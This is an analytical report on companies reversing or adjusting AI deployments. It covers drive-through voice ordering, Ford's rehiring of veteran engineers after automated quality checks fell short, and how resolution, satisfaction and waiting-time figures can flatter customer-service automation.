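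Taco Bell was expanding its use of voice AI as McDonald's withdrew. It had the technology in more than 100 drive-throughs in mid-2024 and said it improved accuracy and shortened waits, according to Restaurant Business. Its parent, Yum Brands, said the technology would free workers to prepare food or serve customers at the counter and did not present it as a way to cut jobs, Fortune (2024) reported.

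In August 2025, Taco Bell's chief digital officer, Dane Mathews, told the Wall Street Journal that he had doubts about automated drive-through ordering. News reports linked his remarks to videos of failed orders, especially one for 18,000 cups of water. The software had transcribed that order correctly. *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (Cyber Daily, 2025) reports that the customer placed it to force a person to take over. A measure of transcription accuracy would not have recorded that the system lacked a limit on quantities or that the customer badly wanted to reach a person.

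Taco Bell kept the system. Restaurant Business reported that Mathews said the company would advise restaurants when to use it and when to monitor it and "jump in as necessary". The system might not help during very busy periods, for example. Presto's workers did this kind of monitoring out of sight, but when a restaurant's own employee does it openly, the restaurant can see the cost on its payroll.

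People get orders wrong too, so neither chain's errors mean much without a comparison to human cashiers. Intel's *Lee's Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru*, a case study that promotes Hi Auto's system, gives the average accuracy of human cashiers as 84.4%. In a pilot at a chicken chain, the system completed more than 94% of orders "on its own" and got 95% right. This compares one vendor's pilot with an industry average, so differences in menus or restaurants could explain part of the gap. After Presto, buyers also have reason to ask whether "on its own" means without help from restaurant staff or without any human help.

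### Whether visible errors led to faster correction

These cases do not show that companies correct visible errors faster. McDonald's ended its trial about three years after it began and 6 to 18 months after the 2023 video. Presto corrected its public account 13 months after launching its own system and a year after the internal warning of October 2022. When Taco Bell reconsidered its use of voice AI, it had been using the technology since at least 2023. It is not known when its restaurants first noticed that the system struggled at busy times.

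But the dates mark different kinds of correction. McDonald's removed a system, Taco Bell changed its advice to restaurants, and Presto changed what it told investors while continuing to use off-site workers. Presto was also under investigation by a regulator that could obtain its internal messages, and without that investigation it might have kept quiet for much longer. McDonald's was running a test, which had to end in a decision whether or not anyone made a video.

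The comparison includes hidden human labour only where someone has exposed it, so it omits any company that still hides such workers. The known cases will therefore tend to make concealment look shorter than it usually is. With one concealed case and two visible ones, even a large difference in timing could come from other differences between the companies rather than from whether the labour was hidden.

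Visibility affected who could report a problem. Any customer with a phone could record a mistake at McDonald's, whereas Presto's customers heard a synthetic voice confirm a correct order and had nothing to report. But videos are a poor guide to how often a system fails. A chain that took a million orders a month with 99% accuracy would still get 10,000 wrong, enough for customers to post many TikTok videos of mistakes.

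### Voice ordering in 2026

All three chains with the best-documented histories now use or are testing voice ordering. McDonald's was trying a new system, ArchIQ, at some drive-throughs by June, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). In September it announced a wider rollout, which will reach the United States from 2027. ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Weighing can catch a missing burger, but it can't catch a misheard order that the kitchen fills as recorded, because the bag will have the correct weight for that order.

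Taco Bell reconsidered its AI drive-throughs but did not reverse the deployment. It had about 500 at the time of Mathews's interview and now has more than 890, in 38 states. According to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*, its supplier, Omilia, says that orders take no longer than they do with a person and that restaurants using the system keep their employees longer. But restaurants with better managers may have adopted the system first, and better management would also help them keep staff. The number of sites also doesn't show how many orders the AI takes, since managers may switch it off at dinner time.

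Voice AI takes 1.1 million orders a month at Checkers and its sister chain Rally's. The share of orders that need help from the crew has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). That may be a real improvement, and there is no evidence that off-site workers are behind it. But this measure, like Presto's non-intervention rate, would also improve if off-site workers were helping with orders instead of the crew.

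## Ford's automated quality checks and the return of experienced engineers

A flaw in a car can take years to show, unlike a mistake in a drive-through order, which the customer may hear within seconds. In June 2026, executives at the American carmaker Ford said the company had relied too heavily on automated quality systems. Over the previous three years, it had added about 350 experienced engineers and other specialists to help correct this.

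Ford's systems inspect parts and check designs. They are not AI agents in the full sense, because they don't talk to customers and the best-documented one leaves repairs to an employee.

### Who the 350 were

In the popular version of the story, Ford dismissed 350 engineers, replaced them with AI and then rehired the same people. Bradley (2026) says in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI". OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also says that Ford replaced engineers with AI, and its summary is labeled "AI generated".

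Ford's own statements do not support this version. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's report of a press call on 24 June, says that many of the 350 were former employees and others came from suppliers. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes Ford's later statement that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", which means some of them had never left. Ford (2026) reports hiring roughly 300 veterans in vehicle engineering alone. The company does not appear to have published how many of the 350 were former employees.

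There is also no evidence that Ford dismissed these engineers because of AI. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes him as vague about why they left and reports that Ford had shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020. Some veterans may have lost their jobs in those cuts, and others may have retired or resigned.

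The case counts as a reversal because Ford brought experienced people into work it had increasingly left to software, although it did not scale the software down.

### What the systems checked

The best-documented system uses ordinary smartphones as cameras on the assembly line to check details such as hose and electrical connections, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). When the software finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who can correct it before the part moves on.

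Accounts that blame these cameras don't fit the dates well. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* says that 900 of them missed defects that experienced staff caught. But Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, described a rollout of 900 cameras in October 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and by then the hiring had been going on for about two years. By June 2026 Ford had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, so it was expanding the system throughout its supposed retreat from it.

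The executives' criticism was mainly about design. Poon said Ford had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had". TechSpot quotes him as saying "adjusting" instead of "ingesting", which would mean Ford had changed its requirements. "Ingesting" is more likely, because *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026) also describes Ford as expecting good results from its existing requirements. Ford has not named the design tools, published their error rates or listed the faults they missed.

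### Faults that no requirement describes

A design requirement is a written condition that a part must meet, such as having a certain length or strength, or surviving a certain temperature. Software can check a design against thousands of these conditions faster than a person can, but it can't find a fault that violates none of them.

Suppose a hose must be 400 mm long and the fittings it connects must be 395 mm apart, each give or take 5 mm. A 395 mm hose and a 400 mm gap both pass, but together they leave the hose 5 mm too short, so a worker has to stretch it into place. A camera will show that the hose is connected, but it may come loose after a few years of vibration. Software could catch the problem if someone had written a requirement for the combination. An engineer who remembers a similar leak on an earlier model might think to check it even without one.

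The effect on the overall result is simple to calculate:

share of faults found = share that the requirements describe × share of those that the software detects

Software can meet its requirements and still miss faults without anyone noticing. If the requirements describe 90% of possible faults and the software detects 95% of those, it finds about 86% of all faults. Even software that detected every fault described would find only 90%. If Ford tested the software against the same requirements, it would score 95%, because the test would leave out the faults that nobody had written down.

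Much of the veterans' knowledge was undocumented, according to TechSpot, so it was missing from the data Ford used to train its tools. The engineers now run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. They have also reprogrammed the AI tools. In the formula's terms, this can raise the share of faults that the requirements describe, and the reviews can catch some of the rest.

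Ford also uses AI in a way that depends less on written requirements. In *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026), Poon explains that software compares the readings from an engine test with those from thousands of earlier tests and flags unusual ones. Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day* reports that the monitoring can flag an engine even when every component is within its limits. It could therefore catch an odd combination like the short hose, if that affected the readings. It would be less useful against a design flaw that every engine shares, because the flawed readings would look normal. To find those flaws, Ford needs other evidence, such as its daily engine teardowns, in which staff test the oil for traces of metal that indicate wear.

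### Costs that arrive years later

Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator". Such an indicator shows a failure only months or years after it happened. Warranty cost also lags, because Ford pays for a repair only after a part has failed and the owner has brought the car in.

If a carmaker stopped having experienced engineers review its designs in 2021, it would start saving on salaries that year. But if a car designed in 2021 went on sale in 2023 with a part that began to fail after three years on the road, warranty costs wouldn't rise until 2026. Until then, the decision would look like a success. By 2026, the company would have sold three years' worth of cars with the same part, and the people who might have recognised the flaw would have been gone for five years.

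The real delay can be longer. In October 2025 Ford recalled more than 1.4 million vehicles built between 2015 and 2020 because of faulty rear-view cameras, according to Fox Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts*.

That recall was part of a record year. Fox Business counted 152 Ford recalls in 2025, and Autoblog's *10 Car Brands With the Most Recalls in 2025* counted 153, covering 12.9 million vehicles. The previous record was 77. The *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 891 vehicle recalls across all manufacturers, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Ford therefore accounted for about 17% of the recalls and 44% of the vehicles.

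Ford's recall total has kept growing. *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports 249 recalls covering 28 million vehicles in two years. If those years are 2025 and 2026, Ford has issued about 96 recalls so far in 2026, fewer than in 2025, but they cover about 15 million vehicles. One of the latest covers more than 700,000 Bronco Sport and Escape models. *Your Ford vehicle could make you sick, automaker says* (Nissen, 2026) reports that at least two people died of carbon monoxide poisoning that may be connected to a defect. Nobody has publicly linked that defect to Ford's AI tools.

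The number of recalls also depends on how hard people look for faults, so a record year can reflect old faults, new scrutiny or both. Autoblog reported that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the company had added inspectors and engineers to find problems earlier, even if that led to more recalls. Regulators can push the number up too. *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) includes a comment from Michael Brooks, head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, that Ford would appear to have "a quality disaster on its hands" to anyone unaware of NHTSA's pressure on the company. NHTSA's figures are consistent with this, since the recalls it influenced across the industry rose from 40 in 2024 to 102 in 2025.

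Ford's accounts show how the delay affects warranty costs. When Ford sells a vehicle, it estimates what repairs and recalls will cost and sets that amount aside. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report for 2025, explains that Ford bases these estimates on past claims. If a new design has a new kind of fault, the estimate will be too low until owners start to report the fault. Ford then has to add money for vehicles it has already sold.

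| Warranty and recall costs, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid during the year | 5,831 | 5,733 |
| Set aside for warranties issued that year | 6,294 | 6,707 |
| Added for warranties issued earlier | 2,690 | 2,266 |
| Total new cost (the two rows above, added) | 8,984 | 8,973 |
| Expected future cost at year end | 14,032 | 17,190 |

Ford said its warranty costs fell in 2025, according to FOX 13's *Ford ranks as the top mainstream brand*. In this table, payments fell by less than 2% and the total new cost fell by about 0.1%, so the claim is accurate on either measure, though neither shows much improvement. The amount Ford expected to pay in future rose by more than a fifth.

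In June 2026 Farley said that falling warranty and recall costs were contributing to savings of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". The accounts for 2025 can't confirm savings made in 2026. Several reports say that Ford expected $1 billion in warranty and materials costs for 2026, which can't be right if it paid $5.7 billion for warranties and recalls alone the year before. The reporters may have confused these costs with Ford's savings target, which was also $1 billion.

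### Whether the engineers caused the improvement

JD Power (2026), an annual survey of new owners by a market research company, is the best evidence that Ford's quality improved. Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles in their first 90 days, compared with an industry average of 175. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands, up from tenth the year before. Its score improved by 41 points, while the industry average improved by 17.

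But 90 days is too short to test whether a car will last. The study counts annoyances as well as breakdowns, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement. JD Power runs a separate dependability study of three-year-old vehicles and published the 2026 results in February as *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026). Ford scored 228 problems per 100 vehicles, worse than the average of 204, according to SlashGear's *JD Power Has Named Its Most Dependable Large Light-Duty Pickup For 2026*.

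The two results are compatible. The three-year-old cars date from about the time Ford began hiring the veteran engineers, who could therefore have had little influence on their design. Quartz reported that Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles make up more of those on the road, but he would not say when. The three-year study will not include the cars that did well in the 90-day study until about 2029.

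Even if the improvement lasts, the engineers may not be the main cause. Ford was 11 points better than the industry average on infotainment, meaning screens, audio and phone connections. That is nearly half of its 23-point lead, and Ford attributes the gain to better software. The veterans seem to have mostly reviewed the design of physical parts. For software, Ford set up a separate 40-person quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests, which The Next Web describes as AI-powered. More automation may therefore have helped Ford reach first place.

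Ford changed much else in the same period. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality staff under one leader. Over a few years it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in these areas. It also brought suppliers into the design process earlier, which it credits with a 30% drop in problems when new vehicles launch. According to CBT News, Galhotra said teams had often worked in isolation and caught defects late. That could explain much of the original quality problem even if the AI tools had worked well.

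The rankings of individual models are another reason for caution. The F-150, Mustang and Super Duty ranked first in their categories in 2026, but they had also done so in 2025, when Ford as a whole was below average.

Galhotra said the veterans were "at the heart" of the turnaround, and they plausibly caught faults the software missed. He and Poon were also admitting a mistake, which companies seldom do without a reason. But they did so the day before JD Power published the good results, when they could present the mistake as one that Ford had already fixed. Ford has not published a list of faults that the reviewers found in designs the software had passed, which would be much stronger evidence.

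It is also unclear how long the problem went unnoticed. Ford has not said when it began to rely on the automated systems or who first objected. If Ford hired the veteran engineers in response to the systems' failures, the company had recognised the problem by about 2023, three years before it told the public.

### Skills that fade without practice

Ford lost expertise because people left, but an organisation can also lose it while keeping the same people, if they stop doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. When designers automate a task, they usually leave a person to watch the system and take over if it fails. That person has little recent practice and does the job only when something has gone wrong, which is when it is hardest.

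Bainbridge argued that this affects judgement as well as manual skill. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn what works by acting and seeing the result. Someone who only watches gets neither kind of practice. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the system can no longer compensate.

The first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they used to run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that such systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. An organisation could therefore automate a task, see good results for years and run into trouble only when its experienced staff retire. Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment, and it doesn't show how quickly skills fade.

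*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

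| | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the software may become less attentive when they work without it.

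The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI over the same six months, so something else may have changed when the clinics introduced AI. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The last row of the table gives some support to these objections, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, something other than lost skill was probably lowering the rate. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so a change in their habits of attention may be more likely.

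A clinic that recorded results only from examinations with AI could not have seen the decline in unassisted work. A carmaker that measured its engineers and software only together would likewise miss a decline in the engineers' own skill. Ford has published nothing that shows whether its remaining engineers had become worse at finding faults, so the research suggests only that this could have happened there.

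The weekly reviews give the veterans regular practice on real designs, and Ford says they work alongside newer staff. Rosenholtz thinks the veterans are there only temporarily, to train their replacements, though Ford has not said so. If he is right, Ford will need younger engineers who have learned to find faults that the software misses, and it will need years of warranty claims to tell whether they have learned this.

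## How the figures stayed good while the work got worse

Ford may wait years for warranty claims to reveal a bad design, while Commonwealth Bank staff could tell within weeks that they were taking more calls. The evidence is also better for some of the six cases than for others.

| Case | Headline figure | What it left out | Who noticed | Time to reversal | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
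| Klarna | Satisfaction on par with people, 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Difficulty of the chats, error rates | Chief executive, by his own account | A little over a year | Weak: mostly his own remarks |
| Commonwealth Bank | 2,000 fewer calls a week | Calls that staff still had to answer | Staff and their union | Under three months | Strong on the staffing error, none on the bot's answers |
| Social Security Administration | Average speed of answer of 7 minutes | Callback waits, 25 million calls without service | A senator's staff, then auditors | About three months, from chatbot to moving staff onto the phones | Strong: auditors recalculated the figures from raw data |
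| Salesforce | 1.5 million conversations, satisfaction about the same as for people | Difficulty of the cases, survey response | Business customers, then reporters | No reversal | Weak on any fall in quality |
| Presto (drive-through) | More than 95% of orders without intervention | Off-site workers who entered the orders | Its own executives, then a regulator | No reversal; 13 months to a corrected account | Strong: internal messages and Presto's own filings |
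| Ford | None published | Faults that no requirement described | Executives, date unknown | Unknown; hiring began around 2023 | Moderate: executives' admissions, no list of missed faults |

Among the other drive-through chains, McDonald's did withdraw its system, about three years after the trial began.

Only the Social Security Administration's numbers show a reported figure improving while the work got worse. This happened with its waiting times between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Nobody has shown that the Commonwealth Bank's bot or Presto's system served customers worse than human staff had.

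### Calls missing from the average

An average describes only the contacts included in it. SSA OIG found that the Social Security phone line's waiting times leave out everyone whose call ended without service.

This exclusion can make an average improve when service is at its worst. If three callers face waits of 10, 20 and 60 minutes and all stay on the line, the average is 30 minutes. If the third gives up after 40 minutes, the average for the two who got through is 15. On the Social Security line, the wait on hold peaked at an hour and 40 minutes in January 2025, the same month that the number of calls abandoned in the queue peaked at 3.4 million. Senator Warren also asked for the median wait, which a few very long waits would not have distorted, but the agency did not have one.

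The audit also gives rare field evidence on people who give up on automation. From May to September 2025, the agency counted about 10 million calls as served by automation and 3.8 million as abandoned in the automated system. The agency did not ask these callers why they abandoned their calls, and some may have dialled the wrong number or changed their minds.

A company can also raise its resolution rate by not counting conversations that customers leave before getting an answer. If an AI agent resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations and customers leave 100 early, the rate is 60% with those 100 counted and 67% without them.

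### What vendors count as a resolution

Organisations can count activity more easily than success. The Social Security Administration at first counted automated responses instead of calls, and Salesforce's chief executive spoke of inquiries "handled". Many vendors infer a resolution from what the customer doesn't do, so their resolution counts can include problems that weren't solved.

Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution by its Help Agent, a ready-made version of the agent on its own help site. Prasad Raje, a senior product executive, explained the rule in Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Salesforce counts an inquiry as resolved if the session has at least two turns of messages and the customer then gives no feedback, doesn't ask for a person and lets the session pass its time limit. The limit is two hours for messages and ten minutes for voice. Asked about a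 customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said, "we have no visibility into why or what they do next."

Salesforce's launch announcement gives a different impression. It says that clients "only pay when it works" and mentions both customers who walk away and those who ask for a human. Both accounts could be true if "walks away" means leaving before the second turn. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a stricter Salesforce rule, that the customer must say the case was resolved. Raje's version is more detailed and comes from the company, so it is probably the one Salesforce uses for billing.

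The software company HubSpot waits 72 hours before counting a conversation as resolved by its AI agent. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the agent must have shared a source or performed an action, and the visitor must not have asked for a person in that time. The conversation still counts as resolved if the visitor complains later. An earlier version of the guide said that any handoff to a person within 72 hours prevented a resolution, but now only a handoff that the visitor initiates does. An employee can therefore take over a conversation and finish the work while HubSpot credits the resolution to its agent.

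Intercom has a similar rule for Fin, under which the client pays if the customer has received an answer and has not asked for more help. Intercom used to call such cases "soft" resolutions and now calls them "assumed". A client objected to the rule in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's customer forum. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told an audience that a staff member's reply would cancel the resolution and the charge.

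Two other vendors add a check by an AI model. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff and a positive assessment from the model. Zendesk argues that "a conversation that simply ends" is not a resolution, and said in May 2026 that a separate evaluation model would confirm every resolution the company charged for. Previously, under the pricing Zendesk introduced in August 2024, some automatic replies counted as resolutions if nobody answered for 72 hours. The stricter rule still doesn't require the customer to confirm anything.

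| Vendor | Main conditions | Does silence count? | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | Customer gets an answer and asks for no more help | Yes, after 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | Two turns, no request for a person, no negative final feedback | Yes, after two hours (messages) or ten minutes (voice) | $2.00 |
| HubSpot | Agent shares a source or acts, visitor asks for no person | Yes, after 72 hours | Sold as credits |
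| Zendesk | AI model confirms the resolution | Yes, after 72 hours, if the model agrees | $1.50 |
| Atlassian | Complete answer, no handoff, AI model judges it resolved | Apparently, if the model agrees | – |

Counting silence as success has some justification, since many people who get a good answer never write back. A company that counted only confirmed resolutions would understate how many cases its agent resolves. But counting silence gives only an upper limit on resolutions, and a short waiting period raises that limit. Mitchell notes that many contact centres consider a case resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days. If an agent promises a refund within ten days and it never arrives, the customer will find out a week after HubSpot or Zendesk has recorded a success.

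Even one company's rates may not be comparable over time. In its launch announcement, Salesforce said its own help agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. By August 2026, it reported 64% of more than 5 million. If the August total was close to 5 million and both rates cover all inquiries to date under the same definition, the agent resolved only about a quarter of the 700,000 inquiries added since the announcement. A change in what Salesforce counted seems more likely than such a sudden drop.

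### What payment per resolution rewards

These definitions also determine what clients pay under outcome-based pricing. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains that there is usually no charge for an unresolved conversation. Sierra, which makes customer service agents, negotiates its definitions with each client. Under the older model, a vendor charges for every conversation and earns the same whether or not it helps. Salesforce still sells such a plan at $2 a conversation.

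A vendor earns money for whatever outcomes the contract counts. Suppose 200 customers confirm that an answer helped and 400 go silent. At Fin's price of 99 cents per outcome, the vendor earns $198 if only confirmations count and $594 if silence counts too. In the second case, two-thirds of its revenue comes from people who never said they were satisfied. If the agent asks a doubtful customer "Would you like to speak to someone?" and the customer says yes, the vendor loses 99 cents. Fin does charge for handoffs that the client has built into a procedure, so it doesn't always lose money this way. There is no published evidence that any of these vendors has made human staff harder to reach in order to earn more. Vendors also need clients to renew, and Salesforce offers full transcripts when a client disputes a bill.

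Flat prices create a second incentive. The vendor receives the same fee for a password reset as for a problem that takes many steps, but pays more for computing on the longer problem. Easy cases are therefore the most profitable, and clients with mostly simple questions may overpay.

The buyer's incentives are not much better. The Postal Service's staff cost $5.91 per package-tracking call. If a company pays Fin's 99 cents first and then $5.91 whenever the answer fails and the customer telephones, its expected cost for each counted resolution is:

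$0.99 + share who telephone × $5.91

This cost stays below $5.91 until about 83% of the customers phone. The prices come from different organisations, so the result is only an illustration, but it shows how a manager judged on cost could report savings from an agent that failed most of the people it supposedly helped. The cost of losing customers to competitors would appear in someone else's budget.

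Few buyers have accepted these terms so far. Mitchell cites an HFS Research survey in which 76% of buyers were open to outcome-based pricing, but only 5% had signed such contracts by July 2026. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math".

### Who answers the survey

In a satisfaction survey, the company asks customers directly, so it doesn't have to interpret their silence, but only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. In this invented example, an AI agent has 60,000 contained contacts and solves the customer's problem in 45,000 of them. Customers are more likely to reply if the agent solved their problem, and everyone who replies correctly reports whether it did.

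| | Solved | Not solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained contacts | 45,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Share who reply | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Replies | 4,500 | 300 | 4,800 |

Reported satisfaction is 4,500 ÷ 4,800, or about 94%, although the agent solved only 75% of the problems.

The survey also understates a decline. Suppose the agent solves only 36,000 contacts, or 60%. The company receives 3,600 favourable replies and 480 unfavourable ones, so reported satisfaction is 88%. Unsolved problems have risen by 60%, from 15,000 to 24,000, but the score has dropped by less than six points and still looks good. The response rate has also fallen, from 8% to 6.8%, but few managers would read that as a warning.

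This error comes from happy and unhappy customers replying at different rates, not from a low response rate by itself. If 2% of both groups replied, the score would be the correct 75%. A difference in reply rates can also understate satisfaction. If 10% of the unhappy customers replied and only 2% of the happy ones, reported satisfaction would be 38%.

Field evidence shows that a survey may cover very little of the work, but not whether it makes the work look better or worse than it is. Few callers answered the Postal Service's survey, but about a quarter of those who did were very dissatisfied, so unhappy customers do sometimes reply. SSA OIG gives no response rate for the Social Security line's post-call survey and did not compare the callers who replied with those who didn't.

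Customer ratings may not match outcomes either. A customer who receives a confident but wrong answer may give it top marks and discover the mistake later.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Companies usually automate the easy part of their work first. The Commonwealth Bank said its bot was "automating simple queries", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). Automating the easy part changes the case mix, the balance of easy and hard cases, for both the bot and the staff.

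Suppose a company receives 60,000 easy cases and 40,000 hard ones. At first people handle everything. Then a bot takes the easy cases.

| | Easy cases solved | Hard cases solved | All cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People handle everything | 57,000 (95%) | 28,000 (70%) | 85,000 (85%) |
| Bot takes the easy cases | 54,000 (90%) | 26,000 (65%) | 80,000 (80%) |

Results have worsened for both kinds of case, and 5,000 more customers have unsolved problems. The company can still truthfully announce that its bot solves 90% of the cases it handles, compared with 85% when people did all the work. The bot's 90% should instead be compared with the 95% that people achieved on the same cases.

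The staff's figures are just as misleading. Their success rate has dropped from 85% to 65%, but 15 of those 20 points come from losing the easy cases. The other five are a real decline, which could happen because a smaller team has less time for each case or because customers arrive already annoyed by the bot. A manager who overlooked the loss of easy cases might conclude that the staff had become much worse and give the bot more of their work.

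The equal satisfaction scores at Klarna and Salesforce can mislead in the same way, because the people there probably had the harder work.

### Help from people and failures that come later

A figure can also count human work as the software's. Presto's non-intervention rate did this because it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. According to the SEC, a Presto executive wrote in January 2022 that the company would move to its own system only once it had "nailed" the use of humans and could match its supplier's accuracy and speed. The high accuracy therefore depended on human workers from the start. The rules at Fin and HubSpot can have a similar but smaller effect when an employee steps in unasked and solves the problem.

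Some failures happen only after the organisation has finished measuring. Klarna announced a 25% drop in repeat inquiries after one month, too soon to include customers who came back in the second month. Ford's vehicles can pass every factory check and fail years later, and Kavermann reports that Ford's quality problems have cost billions of dollars in warranty claims and recalls. Late failures have had less time to appear in a new system, so its early results will look better than its later ones even if its quality never changes, and companies tend to announce results early.

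### Four different failures

The figures were misleading in similar ways, but the underlying failures differed. Customers heard McDonald's system get orders wrong, and Klarna's critics complained of generic answers. Someone who read or listened to enough conversations could find poor answers like these.

The Commonwealth Bank wrongly forecast how many staff it would need. Its spokesperson told Information Age that the bank "should have been more thorough in our assessment of the roles required". A reviewer could have found all the bot's calls satisfactory and still missed the problem, which was the number of calls that reached staff.

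The Social Security Administration and Presto used misleading definitions, which better software would not have corrected. The agency presented its average as a waiting time, and Presto presented its rate as evidence of automation.

Ford's systems missed defects because Ford had not given them the information they needed. Charles Poon, who is in charge of hardware engineering, said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it", according to Kavermann.

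Salesforce doesn't clearly belong in any of these groups, because nobody has shown that its own customers got worse support.

### Whether people were measured any better

A defender of these systems could object that organisations measured human service just as badly, and the cases give this objection a lot of support. Before the chatbot existed, the Social Security Administration set a goal in its plan for 2022 to 2026 of reducing its average speed of answer, which measures the wait for a human. Its figure for issues that employees resolved on first contact comes only from callers who chose to reply. The US tax agency's chat records showed impossible workloads for its staff.

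Flawed figures for an AI agent don't prove that people did the work better. At Klarna, for instance, the human service may have been poor too. To show that automation lowered quality, a company would need sound measurements of both the agent's work and the human work it replaced, and none of the six companies has published them.

However, a flawed measure can still show change if its flaws stay the same. In the survey example, the true rate of 75% appeared as 94%, but a later fall in the reported rate to 88% would still have shown a decline. Automation often changes the flaws. For example, the post-call survey no longer covers calls that move to the Social Security chatbot. Similarly, a contact centre that counted a problem as resolved if the customer didn't call back within 30 days may adopt a vendor's 72-hour rule. Its resolution rate can then rise on the day of the switch without any customer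 getting better service.

Moving work to software can also remove information that the figures never captured. Commonwealth Bank staff knew that calls were rising because they were answering them, and they told their union. An employee who gives the same useless answer all day may complain about it, whereas an AI agent will usually keep giving it unless someone has built a way to flag the problem. But an AI agent can leave a written record of every conversation, which many phone calls between people never had. The Social Security Administration reviews transcripts of its calls, so it may have much of the evidence missing from its published figures.

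## How common reversals are

Six cases can't show how often organisations reverse an AI deployment. Results from several related surveys range from about 5% to more than two-thirds, largely because the surveys asked different people about different things. The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Robert Half supplies staff, Careerminds helps dismissed workers find new jobs, and Orgvue and Visier make software for planning or analysing a workforce.

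### What employers report

*Navigating the AI era*, a Robert Half report, found that 32% of US hiring managers who had eliminated positions after implementing AI had since added them back. The figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers that an outside firm ran for Robert Half, and which Fortune (2026) dates to April 2026. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* shortens the result to "3 in 10 employers", which sounds like all employers. The first wording is probably right, because a Robert Half executive described the result the same way to WPXI, a US television station. If, for example, 40% of employers had cut jobs because of AI, 32% of them would be only about 13% of all employers.

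A manager who restored one of ten cut positions apparently counts the same as one who restored all ten. Companies can also restore positions for reasons unrelated to the AI's quality. In a Canadian version of the survey, 34% had restored positions. The two most common reasons, each cited by 38%, were that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that business had grown, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

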